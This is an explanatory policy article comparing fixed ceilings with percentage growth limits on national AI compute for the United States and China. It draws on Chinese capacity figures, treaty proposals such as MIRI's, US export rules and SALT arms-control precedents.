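# Limits on the growth of national AI compute compared with fixed ceilings

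## What would be limited, and where the two countries start

Limits on national AI compute are rules under which two or more states would restrict how much computing power ("compute") each has for training and running artificial intelligence systems. A fixed ceiling sets a maximum that stays the same from year to year. A growth limit lets a country keep building but restricts how much it can add each year, either to a percentage of what it already has or to a set amount. The choice matters most when the countries start with unequal amounts of compute, as the United States and China do. Depending on the rule, the country with less can stay behind, catch up or fall further back. No such limit is in force between the two countries, so comparing the rules means working from proposals and arithmetic, and the arithmetic requires a few definitions and a starting point.

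### Operations, speed, stock and flow

Engineers measure AI work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each one a single addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a building full of chips.

The two are easy to confuse and a treaty could use either, so an example helps. Nvidia's H100, the chip in which most estimates count, has a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. A cluster of 100,000 H100s therefore has a rated speed of 10^20 FLOP/s. Suppose training achieves 40% of the rating and lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

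10^20 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

Half as many chips could do the same work in 200 days. A rule about FLOP therefore doesn't limit how many chips a country owns, and one about FLOP/s doesn't limit how long the chips run.

The other distinction is between stock and flow. The stock, or installed capacity, is the combined speed of all the AI chips a country has in place on a given day, and the flow is what it adds in a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 and that the flow was 2.7 times that of 2024. When a stock triples in a year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old. A country that stopped building in January 2025 but kept all its chips would have ended the year with a third of the compute it would have had if it had grown at the average pace.

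### Three things a treaty could cap

A cap on a single training run would limit the FLOP any developer may use to train one model. It would target the most capable systems and leave the rest of the industry alone. A country could still accumulate chips and train any number of models below the cap.

A cap on a single cluster would limit the FLOP/s at one site. The capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which puts the record at 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 300,000 the following June. China is behind on this measure too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But a cluster cap would not limit growth in the number of mid-sized sites, and China has many of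 these. It had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips at the end of 2025, according to a government survey reported by Gao (2026) in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, and 52 by the end of September 2026, according to Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*.

A cap on a nation's installed capacity would cover training, research experiments, and inference, which means running finished models for users. Covering all of these uses would make the cap hard to evade by splitting up the work, but also expensive, because most of the capped chips would be serving customers. Interfax reported that Liu Wenqiang, vice-president of a Chinese industry-research centre, expects inference to take 85% of China's AI computing by 2030.

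Growth limits apply most naturally to national capacity, because a country accumulates chips from year to year, whereas the compute used in one training run doesn't carry over to the next. A treaty could still let the permitted size of a training run or cluster rise on a schedule.

### What the United States has

The United States publishes no official total, so estimates start from chip sales, company disclosures and surveys of known sites. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The Carnegie and Epoch shares don't form a trend, because some of the five companies'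 chips are abroad and other American companies also own chips. Both suggest an American share of around 70 to 75%.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026. Three-quarters of that would be about 11 million for the United States. This figure is rough because it multiplies two estimates, one of which dates from when the world had perhaps half as many chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* offers only a partial check, since its survey of individual data centres covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026.

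American growth is also an inference. If the United States held its share of the world's stock, which tripled in 2025, its own stock roughly tripled too. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that quarterly additions of AI capacity worldwide had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The world had 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 10 million of them added that year. If additions rose another 2.5-fold in 2026, the stock would reach about 40 million by the end of the year, an increase of about 170%, compared with 200% in 2025.

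### What China has

China does publish a total for AI computing capacity, which officials call intelligent computing power. It is measured in EFLOPS (10^18 FLOP/s). *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) gives the industry ministry's figure for June 2025, and Gao cites the National Data Administration's figure for the end of that year. There are three figures for 2026 so far, from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), a Xinhua dispatch (2026) and the Interfax report. Interfax's figure was 146% higher than a year earlier, so the September 2025 figure can be calculated too.

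| End of | Stock, EFLOPS | Added in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 (derived) | about 266 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | about 536 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 292 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 303 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 407 |

The headline growth rate of 146% overstates the recent pace, because a third of the year's increase came in the last quarter of 2025. That jump may have been a real surge or a change in what officials counted. From December 2025 to September 2026 the stock grew by 63%, or about 92% at a yearly rate, which is slower than the world growth described above.

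The National Data Administration's figure measures 16-bit (FP16) computing, at which one H100 delivers about a thousandth of an EFLOPS. At face value, China had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the United States had about seven times as many. The true ratio could differ considerably. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that Epoch AI bases its H100-equivalents on 8-bit ratings. The result also depends on how different chips are added together. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute by rated speed, but Epoch AI cautions that the rating may not reflect real performance. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which counts of hardware inside China leave out.

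Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, takes the rented chips into account. It compares the American installed base with all the compute available to Chinese firms under two American policies. If Washington strikes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent through American cloud companies, the ratio peaks at 7 in 2027 and falls to 5 or 3 by 2030, depending on how well China's own chip production goes. If Washington tightens its controls and enforces them, the ratio reaches 12 in 2027. By 2030 it is 17 if Chinese production disappoints, or 5 if it does well. These figures are scenarios, not measurements, but their range of 3 to 17 for 2030 suggests that the inequality a treaty would have to deal with depends heavily on when the parties sign and on what happens to export controls in the meantime.

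### China's target for 2030

In September 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published its five-year plan for the sector, MIIT's *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026). The plan sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030, from a base of 1,590 in 2025. It gives no number format, but the base equals the National Data Administration's FP16 figure, so the target is presumably in FP16 too. The implied growth is

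(9,800 ÷ 1,590)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 44% a year.

Press reports often describe the target as a fourfold increase. Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026) shows that this figure is measured from June 2026, when the stock was already near 2,200 EFLOPS. Counting from September 2026, the stock needs to grow by about 37% a year to reach the target on time. Spreading the fourfold increase over the plan's full five years gives 32% a year, which is too low.

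Either rate is well below China's current growth rate. China added 407 EFLOPS in the third quarter of 2026. If it added the same amount in each of the 17 quarters to the end of 2030, it would reach about 9,500 EFLOPS and nearly meet the target. Its percentage growth would still fall, because each addition would be a smaller share of a larger stock, and this effect matters for every growth rule. The plan sounds like rapid expansion when stated as a sixfold rise, but it only requires China to keep adding chips at about its current quarterly pace.

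Even continuing at the current pace may be difficult. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the ministry, expects that domestic AI servers could be in short supply over the plan's five years, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国拟有序部署十万卡级智算集群 加大国产晶片适配力度*. The target of 9,800 is also not a limit, and Beijing has not offered to stop there.

### Talks, controls and no limit

The idea of slowing AI by agreement became prominent in the second half of 2026. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support international efforts to "pace the frontier" of automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. As Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) points out, the letter did not define the mechanism, so it is not a proposal for a compute cap. In September, Anthropic's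 chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for pacing and tied it to tighter export controls that would keep the democracies' lead as large as possible.

Beijing saw that second part as the call's real purpose. Its foreign ministry dismissed the call as fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called it a Cold War playbook, according to an opinion piece in The Brussels Times (2026). The same piece argues that a slowdown would freeze the race while America leads, which is the standard objection to any freeze from the country that is behind. According to the Center for American Progress report, China's state broadcaster had already set two conditions for talks. The parties must separate genuine security threats from mere technological competition, and Washington must show that the rules bind its own companies. Neither condition excludes a compute limit outright. On the American side,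 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the AI talks, said on 8 September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

Presidents Trump and Xi met in May, in Washington in late September, and in Shenzhen in November. In Washington they agreed on a line for reporting AI emergencies and a two-month extension of the trade truce, but Xi did not agree to slow down, according to The Brussels Times. In Shenzhen they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said afterwards that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

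Meanwhile, the United States tightened its own limit on 16 November, days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting American compute in overseas data centres. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to five countries with a high risk of diversion, most of them in Southeast Asia, and narrows Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories, as Rhodium Group describes. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remains the most advanced chip China may buy under licence, and Bessent reported that China was ordering few of them.

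These controls are the closest thing the two countries have to a compute limit. They are one-sided, China never agreed to them, and they restrict the flow of chips into China, not its existing stock. They would also affect any later agreement. A treaty that allowed China to add a set amount of compute each year would be worth much less to Beijing if export controls kept it from buying or making that amount.

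### A leader with 100 and a trailing power with 20

Because the real figures are so uncertain, the examples from here on use round numbers to compare rules. A leader starts with 100 units of installed capacity and a trailing power starts with 20. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for the United States and China. Their ratio of 5 puts the trailing power somewhat closer to the leader than the rough ratio of 7 calculated above.

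Three measures describe how far the trailing power is behind. The compute ratio is the leader's stock divided by the trailing power's, here 100/20 = 5. The absolute gap is the difference between the two stocks, here 80 units. The time lag is the number of years the trailing power needs to reach the leader's present stock, which depends on how fast the trailing power grows. If its stock doubles every year, it grows from 20 to 100 units in about 2.3 years.

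The ratio, the lag and the absolute gap can move in different directions. If the leader's stock grows from 100 units to 150 in one year while the trailing power's grows from 20 to 40, the ratio falls from 5 to 3.75, but the absolute gap grows from 80 units to 110. The lag shortens to about 1.9 years if the trailing power keeps doubling its stock every year.

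## Fixed ceilings and whom they bind

A fixed ceiling on compute can take three forms. A freeze holds each state at what it already has. Unequal ceilings let both states build up to different limits in an agreed ratio, such as five units for the leading state to three for the trailing one. An equal ceiling sets the same limit for both. All three eventually stop growth, but they differ in which state has to stop first and how much compute each has when growth ends.

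### The time until a ceiling binds

A ceiling has no effect on a state until the state's stock reaches it. Suppose a state holds S units, its stock grows at a rate g per year, and the ceiling is C. After t years it holds S(1 + g)^t, and the ceiling binds when this equals C. Solving for t gives

t = ln(C/S) / ln(1 + g)

Suppose the leader has 100 units, the trailing power has 20, both double their stocks every year (g = 1), and each faces a ceiling of 200 units. The leader reaches the ceiling after ln 2 / ln 2 = 1 year and the trailing power after ln 10 / ln 2 ≈ 3.3 years. In the 2.3 years between, the leader's stock stays at 200 while the trailing power's keeps doubling. The absolute gap widens from 80 units to 160 in the first year, then falls to 120 after two years, 40 after three, and zero when the trailing power reaches the ceiling.

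Those 2.3 years don't depend on the height of the ceiling, C. When both states grow at the same rate, the difference between their arrival times is ln(100/20) / ln 2, which does not include C. Raising the ceiling to 400 units gives each state one more year of growth but doesn't change the interval. A leader that negotiates a higher equal ceiling can grow for longer, but the trailing power still catches up 2.3 years after the leader stops.

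In a freeze, each state's ceiling C equals its current stock S, so the limit binds both on the first day (ln 1 = 0). The compute ratio stays at 5 and the absolute gap at 80 units. The time lag becomes infinite because the trailing power never reaches the leader's present stock. Unequal ceilings of 200 and 120 units would bind the leader after one year and the trailing power after about 2.6 years, and the ratio would settle at 1.67. Ceilings of 200 and 40 units, an agreed ratio of 5 to 1, would stop both states after one year, as in a freeze that began a year later.

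The formula gives a negative time when the ceiling is below the compute a state already has. Under an equal ceiling of 60 units, the leader would have to switch off 40 of its 100 units, while the trailing power could triple its compute.

Countries' actual growth rates will probably differ, and this matters more than the height of the ceiling. At the end of 2025, the United States had roughly 11 million H100-equivalents and China had roughly 1.6 million. Under an equal ceiling of 20 million, the United States would reach the limit in about seven months if its stock grew by 170% a year. China would need about 3.9 years at its recent pace of 92% a year, or 6.9 years at the 44% that its plan for 2030 implies. An equal ceiling would allow the trailing power to catch up, but it would still have to make or buy the chips.

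### What the published proposals would cap

The most detailed proposal for a fixed limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI much more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. An earlier draft treaty, built around a global compute cap, also starts its ban at 10^24 FLOP but begins regulation at 10^21.

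Other proposals would set the limit much higher. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international AI agreements and find numerical thresholds in four. The three besides the MIRI agreement are a "pause button" plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Proposal | Largest training run, FLOP | Largest cluster, FLOP/s | Licensing or monitoring begins at |
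|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | none given | 10^22 FLOP; 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | none given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^19 | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^20 | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP/s |

The limits on training runs differ by a factor of 1,000, and nobody has the evidence to settle which is right. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that nobody knows how much training compute a dangerous system would need. MIRI therefore sets its limit well below the compute used to train today's best models. A run at that limit would cost around a million dollars.

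None of the four thresholds limits a nation's total compute. The closest measure in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison is a cap on chip production, which appears in two of the eight proposals and would restrict the flow of new chips. Caps on the size of training runs or clusters would not limit how many a country could have. At 40% of its rated speed, an H100 would take about 29,000 days to do 10^24 FLOP, so the United States, with 11 million H100-equivalents, could in principle finish about 380 runs of that size every day, and China, with 1.6 million, about 55. Aguirre's cluster limit of 10^20 FLOP/s equals about 100,000 H100s, so the United States could divide its stock among 110 sites at the limit and then build a hundred more. Both countries would face the same limit on any one model or site, but the larger stock would still allow more experiments, models and users, and the ratio of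 US to Chinese compute, now about 7, could keep rising.

The MIRI agreement would also preserve some of the existing difference between countries' models. People could keep using any model that predates the agreement, including those trained with more compute than the limit allows, and could train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. China and the United States would each keep their models, but neither could train a successor with that much compute. A training limit that looks equal would therefore partly freeze the two countries' positions at the time of signing. Scher and colleagues count the loss of America's lead among the disadvantages of their agreement, but this provision would preserve part of that lead.

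### The country caps of January 2025

One government, that of the United States, has unilaterally tried to cap other countries' compute. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) announced as a way to keep the world's AI running "on American rails". According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy unlimited advanced chips. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. All other countries were in the middle tier and could buy chips up to a quota.

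The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, set these country allocations in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's rated speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The rule contained three kinds of limit:

- A fixed amount. Each middle-tier country could import 49,901 H100-equivalents in total through 2027. This was not an annual quota: a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until after 2027 for more.
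- An amount that rose on a schedule. For companies from these countries that met strict security conditions, the limit was about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, rising to 270,000 a year later and 320,000 a year after that.
- A share. American companies had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. The 7% would have grown whenever the company did.

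The schedule allowed growth of 170% in 2026 but only 19% in 2027, so it did not limit growth to a constant percentage or a constant amount. The fixed quota also had a loophole, because purchases of up to 1,699 H100-equivalents needed no licence and did not count towards the country's total.

A uniform quota affects countries very differently. CSIS puts Yemen in the middle tier along with India, Switzerland and Malaysia. Yemen had no prospect of using up its quota of 49,901 H100-equivalents, but Malaysia was on course for about 3.5 gigawatts of data centres by 2027, with nearly half of that capacity designed for the most advanced Nvidia chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 megawatts, so the quota would have filled about 50 megawatts, or 3% of the capacity designed for those chips. American cloud companies could have used part of the rest under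 their own allowance, but a Malaysian company without special status could not.

Washington never applied the quotas, so nobody knows how they would have worked. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS announced that it planned to withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime. The formal withdrawal came in November 2026, as part of the rule on overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026).

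That newer rule also contains a fixed threshold, but it applies to each site. Exporters need a licence to supply any foreign data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million TPP, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* converts this to about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. Like the cluster caps, the threshold does not limit how many separate small sites a Chinese company may use.

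Washington also tried a ratio in January 2026, when it issued rules that let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200 chips as American customers buy. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* objects that this could permit as many as 2 million sales, while the United States has 9 to 12 times as much compute as China. That estimate is well above the ratio of 7 from official Chinese figures, and the difference shows a practical weakness of unequal ceilings. Before two states can agree on a ratio, they have to decide whether it should reflect how much compute each has now, and they may disagree about how much that is.

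### Permanent second place

A freeze is the simplest ceiling to write down, but probably the hardest to get Beijing to sign. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI that keeps it in second place permanently. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both sides. The threat works by making refusal worse for Beijing, so better terms would still help by making the deal itself more attractive.

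The word "permanently" matters most in their test. A freeze fails, and so does any ratio other than one to one, however generous. An equal ceiling passes, even if China needs most of a decade to reach it, and some growth limits might pass too. In *alesziegler's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler goes further and expects either a continuing race or an equal ceiling for both, arguing that neither power will accept a subordinate position. That ceiling would be on AI capabilities rather than compute, though, and the post gives little evidence for the claim. CSIS makes the related point that telling a middle-tier country it was never going to win is very different from forbidding it to try. It expected countries under a quota to look for ways around American suppliers, but the quotas never took effect, so the prediction was never tested.

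Arms control provides better evidence. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an Interim Agreement as part of SALT I, the first round of their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The agreement was essentially a five-year freeze, during which neither side could start building additional fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. A protocol capped missile launchers on submarines at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. The text gives no totals for land-based launchers, but by American count the United States had 1,054 and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The freeze therefore left the Soviet Union with more launchers in both categories. President Nixon could accept this because the United States had more bombers, which the agreement did not cover, and more advanced missile technology.

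When Congress approved the SALT I interim agreement in September 1972, it adopted an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. In November 1974, at Vladivostok, President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which up to 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the Senate never ratified, kept the ceiling of 2,400 and lowered it to 2,250 from 1981. According to data the two governments exchanged at the signing, the 2,400 ceiling would have required cuts only from the Soviet Union, which had 2,504 launchers and bombers and would have had to scrap about 100. The United States had 2,283 and could have added more.

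The freeze lasted because both sides treated it as temporary, and the side with the lower number demanded equality almost at once, even though it was not clearly weaker. China would have more reason to demand equality because its shortfall would be much larger. The precedent is less encouraging about whether the leader would accept it. Moscow had to give up only about 4% of its total to reach 2,400, and it kept other advantages, such as larger missiles. An equal ceiling on compute would either take far more from the United States or make it wait while China multiplied its stock several times over.

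### The leader's objection

The American objection to an equal ceiling is that it would require the leading country to stop while its rival catches up. President Trump attacked Dario Amodei's call for pacing, but the two agree that China must not catch up, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for the United States to slow down, and none of them had a clear answer. She attributes much of the anxiety to mistaken impressions of Chinese strength, such as treating China's ambitions as achievements. If some lead, say two years, is enough, negotiators can look for a ceiling that preserves it for as long as possible. If a larger lead is always better, no equal ceiling can satisfy the leader, because every equal ceiling lets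 the lead in compute fall to zero.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* partly answers the objection. It estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not learn from American models and methods. It also points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the one before. If a step takes ten times as much, for example, a country that gives up half its compute loses only 0.3 of a step. This is a good argument that the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead, but a weaker one for an equal ceiling. An equal ceiling would eventually remove the whole American advantage in compute, and the United States would have to rely on better methods, data or researchers to stay ahead. It might still accept the ceiling if it expected export controls to keep China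 below it, but then Beijing would have reason to regard the promised equality as worthless.

### How a fixed ceiling loosens

A fixed ceiling on training compute permits more capable models over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three every year, and adds that recent progress looks much faster. At the threefold rate, a ceiling of C would allow after t years what required C × 3^t when the treaty was signed. After ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow what once required 10^26 FLOP, the level at which the Diffusion Framework set the frontier.

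A week after the Framework's publication, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 reasoning model at a fraction of the computing cost. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* warned that the Framework's chip quotas could become obsolete as AI evolved. It also argued that efficiency gains do not replace compute, because developers use them to build bigger and better models with the chips they have. A binding ceiling would rule that out. Better methods would then become the main way to make progress, and both states would have a strong reason to assign their best researchers to developing them.

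If methods improve threefold a year, a fivefold advantage in compute is equivalent to ln 5 / ln 3 ≈ 1.5 years of progress in methods. Two states at the same ceiling could therefore be as far apart in effective compute as the leader and trailing power in the example, if one kept its methods secret and stayed a year and a half ahead. This assumes that better methods multiply the value of all compute equally, which is a simplification.

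The effect of better chips on a ceiling depends on whether it counts chips or performance. If a treaty counted chips, each new generation would loosen the ceiling. CSIS calculates that roughly 13,200 of Nvidia's later GB300 chips match the performance of about 50,000 H100s, so a country allowed 50,000 chips of any kind could nearly quadruple its compute by replacing its H100s with GB300s. The Diffusion Framework avoided this by counting performance, so the permitted computing speed stayed the same as chips improved. CSIS describes the framework's quotas as shrinking because the same allocation covered fewer of the newer chips, but they shrank only relative to what countries without a quota could have. Newer chips could still loosen such a limit somewhat, because faster memory and better connections between chips let a cluster do more useful work at the same rated speed. Newer chips also make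 the permitted compute cheaper to run and any compute above the limit easier to hide.

SALT I had a similar weakness. It limited launchers but allowed modernisation, and during the freeze both sides fitted missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets, so the number of warheads rose while launchers stayed within the limits. The Vladivostok terms addressed this with a separate limit on missiles with multiple warheads.

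An AI treaty could also limit research. Scher and colleagues would ban work that makes frontier training more efficient, and MIRI suggests that monitored training runs use only methods that existed before the agreement. This would keep the capabilities achievable with 10^24 FLOP roughly stable, provided that inspectors could tell old methods from new ones and that nobody did the research in secret, which would be much easier than hiding a data centre.

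The alternative is to lower the ceiling as methods improve, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider necessary to keep covering dangerous systems. Lowering a limit on training runs means changing a number, and the draft treaty with the 10^24 limit provides for a review at least once a year. But if the limit is on national stock, countries have to get rid of chips. To offset threefold annual progress, an equal ceiling of 200 units would have to fall to about 67 after one year and 22 after two. By then the leader, which had 100 units when it signed, would have switched off nearly four-fifths of them, while the trailing power could keep its original 20.

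## Percentage growth limits

A percentage growth limit would let both states keep building, so neither would have to switch off chips to comply. Each state's stock could rise by at most a set share, g, every year. A state that starts with S0 units could have, after t years, at most

S(t) = S0(1 + g)^t

### The ratio stays constant and the gap grows

Let the leader start with L0 units and the trailing power with T0, and let both grow as fast as the limit allows. After t years the compute ratio is

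L0(1 + g)^t / (T0(1 + g)^t) = L0 / T0

The growth factor cancels, so the ratio stays where it was on the first day, whatever g is. In the absolute gap the factor doesn't cancel:

L0(1 + g)^t − T0(1 + g)^t = (L0 − T0)(1 + g)^t

The gap therefore grows by the same percentage as the stocks. With 100 and 20 units at the start and a limit of 50% a year, the figures are:

| Year | Leader | Trailing power | Ratio | Gap |
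|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 80 |
| 1 | 150 | 30 | 5 | 120 |
| 2 | 225 | 45 | 5 | 180 |
| 3 | 338 | 68 | 5 | 270 |
| 4 | 506 | 101 | 5 | 405 |
| 5 | 759 | 152 | 5 | 607 |

After five years, the trailing power has more than seven times the compute it started with, but still only a fifth of the leader's.

Whether the ratio or the gap matters more depends on how a country uses its compute. If each step up in capability requires multiplying the compute used, as ChinaTalk argues, the ratio determines how far ahead the leader's best model can be, and the limit preserves that advantage without enlarging it. The gap matters more if most of the chips run finished models, because it determines how much more AI work the leader can do each day.

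Goldstein and Salib's objection to a freeze also applies to percentage growth limits, because a trailing power that can never improve the ratio of its compute to the leader's is in second place permanently. Unlike a freeze, though, growth limits would at least let it build the data centres its own economy needs.

### Slower growth means a longer lag

The trailing power reaches the leader's present stock after τ years, when T0(1 + g)^τ = L0. Writing R for the ratio L0/T0 and solving for τ gives

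τ = ln(R) / ln(1 + g)

| Growth a year | Lag at a ratio of 5 | Lag at a ratio of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 200% | 1.5 years | 1.8 years |
| 100% | 2.3 years | 2.8 years |
| 50% | 4.0 years | 4.8 years |
| 20% | 8.8 years | 10.7 years |
| 0% (a freeze) | never | never |

Because the compute ratio R is constant, slower growth (a lower g) always means a longer lag. A country with one-fifth of the leader's compute is about 1.5 years behind when compute triples annually, as the world's stock did in 2025, and about 4 years behind under a 50% annual limit. An agreement that slowed both countries from tripling to 50% growth would therefore leave their compute ratio unchanged but put the trailing country about two and a half years further behind.

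This should make a strict limit more attractive to Washington than it first appears. Solving the formula for a two-year lead in compute gives 1 + g = 5^(1/2) ≈ 2.24, or growth of 124% a year. Any lower limit gives a longer lead. For the same reason, Beijing might prefer a loose limit, even though it lets the absolute gap grow faster.

The lag in AI itself would change much less, because methods also improve. If they improve threefold a year in both countries, the rate MIRI cites, what each country can achieve grows by a factor of 3(1 + g) a year, and the lag at a compute ratio of 5 is ln(5) / ln(3(1 + g)). The lag is 0.7 years when compute triples annually, 1.1 years under a 50% limit and 1.5 years under a freeze. Slowing compute growth from a tripling to 50% a year therefore adds about four months. This estimate assumes that both countries learn of new methods at the same time, which secrecy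 could prevent.

### A target of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year

The best-known proposal for a percentage limit applies to training runs. In *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (30 March 2023), Cleo Nardo proposed that humanity limit the growth of machine-learning training runs to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from 2020 to 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this limit allows growth of about 58% a year (10^0.2 ≈ 1.58). The permitted size would double every 18 months and rise a hundredfold every decade.

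The number came from Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose suggestion prompted the post. Nardo added that training runs had grown at about this pace before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that began the deep-learning boom. Nardo based the proposal on the 2°C target in the Paris climate agreement, and attached no policy or justification to the number so that people who disagreed about both could still support it.

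A percentage needs a starting amount, and Nardo set it at 10^24 FLOP, roughly the size of training runs in 2022 on Epoch AI's chart. The limit in year Y is then

log10(limit) = 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)

Nardo's yearly table runs from 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to 4 × 10^29 in 2050, with 10^25 in 2027 and 10^26 in 2032. The baseline date was 1 January 2022, more than a year before the post. Nardo reasoned that if the baseline were the day of the negotiation, anyone who wanted a looser limit could get one by prolonging the talks.

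The past date made the target very strict. Nardo estimated that GPT-4 had taken 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which the schedule doesn't reach until March 2029, and accepted that the target amounted to a moratorium on anything bigger until then. Nardo argued that the economy would need five to ten years to absorb GPT-4 and its predecessor anyway.

Developers have exceeded the schedule by a growing factor. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4 in 2022, the year of Nardo's anchor. For 2023, Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives an estimate for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 was for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025.

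| Year | Nardo's limit, FLOP | A large run of that year, FLOP | Times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.0 × 10^24 | GPT-4, 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| 2023 | 1.6 × 10^24 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5 × 10^25 | 32 |
| 2024 | 2.5 × 10^24 | Grok 3, possibly 3 × 10^26 | 120 |
| 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 126 |

Under the schedule, a training run the size of Grok 4 would not be allowed until mid-2035. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, when the limit was less than 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Their median forecast is that 81 models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. Nardo thought the existing trend was 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or about threefold growth, but Epoch AI now estimates that growth since 2020 has been 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or fivefold.

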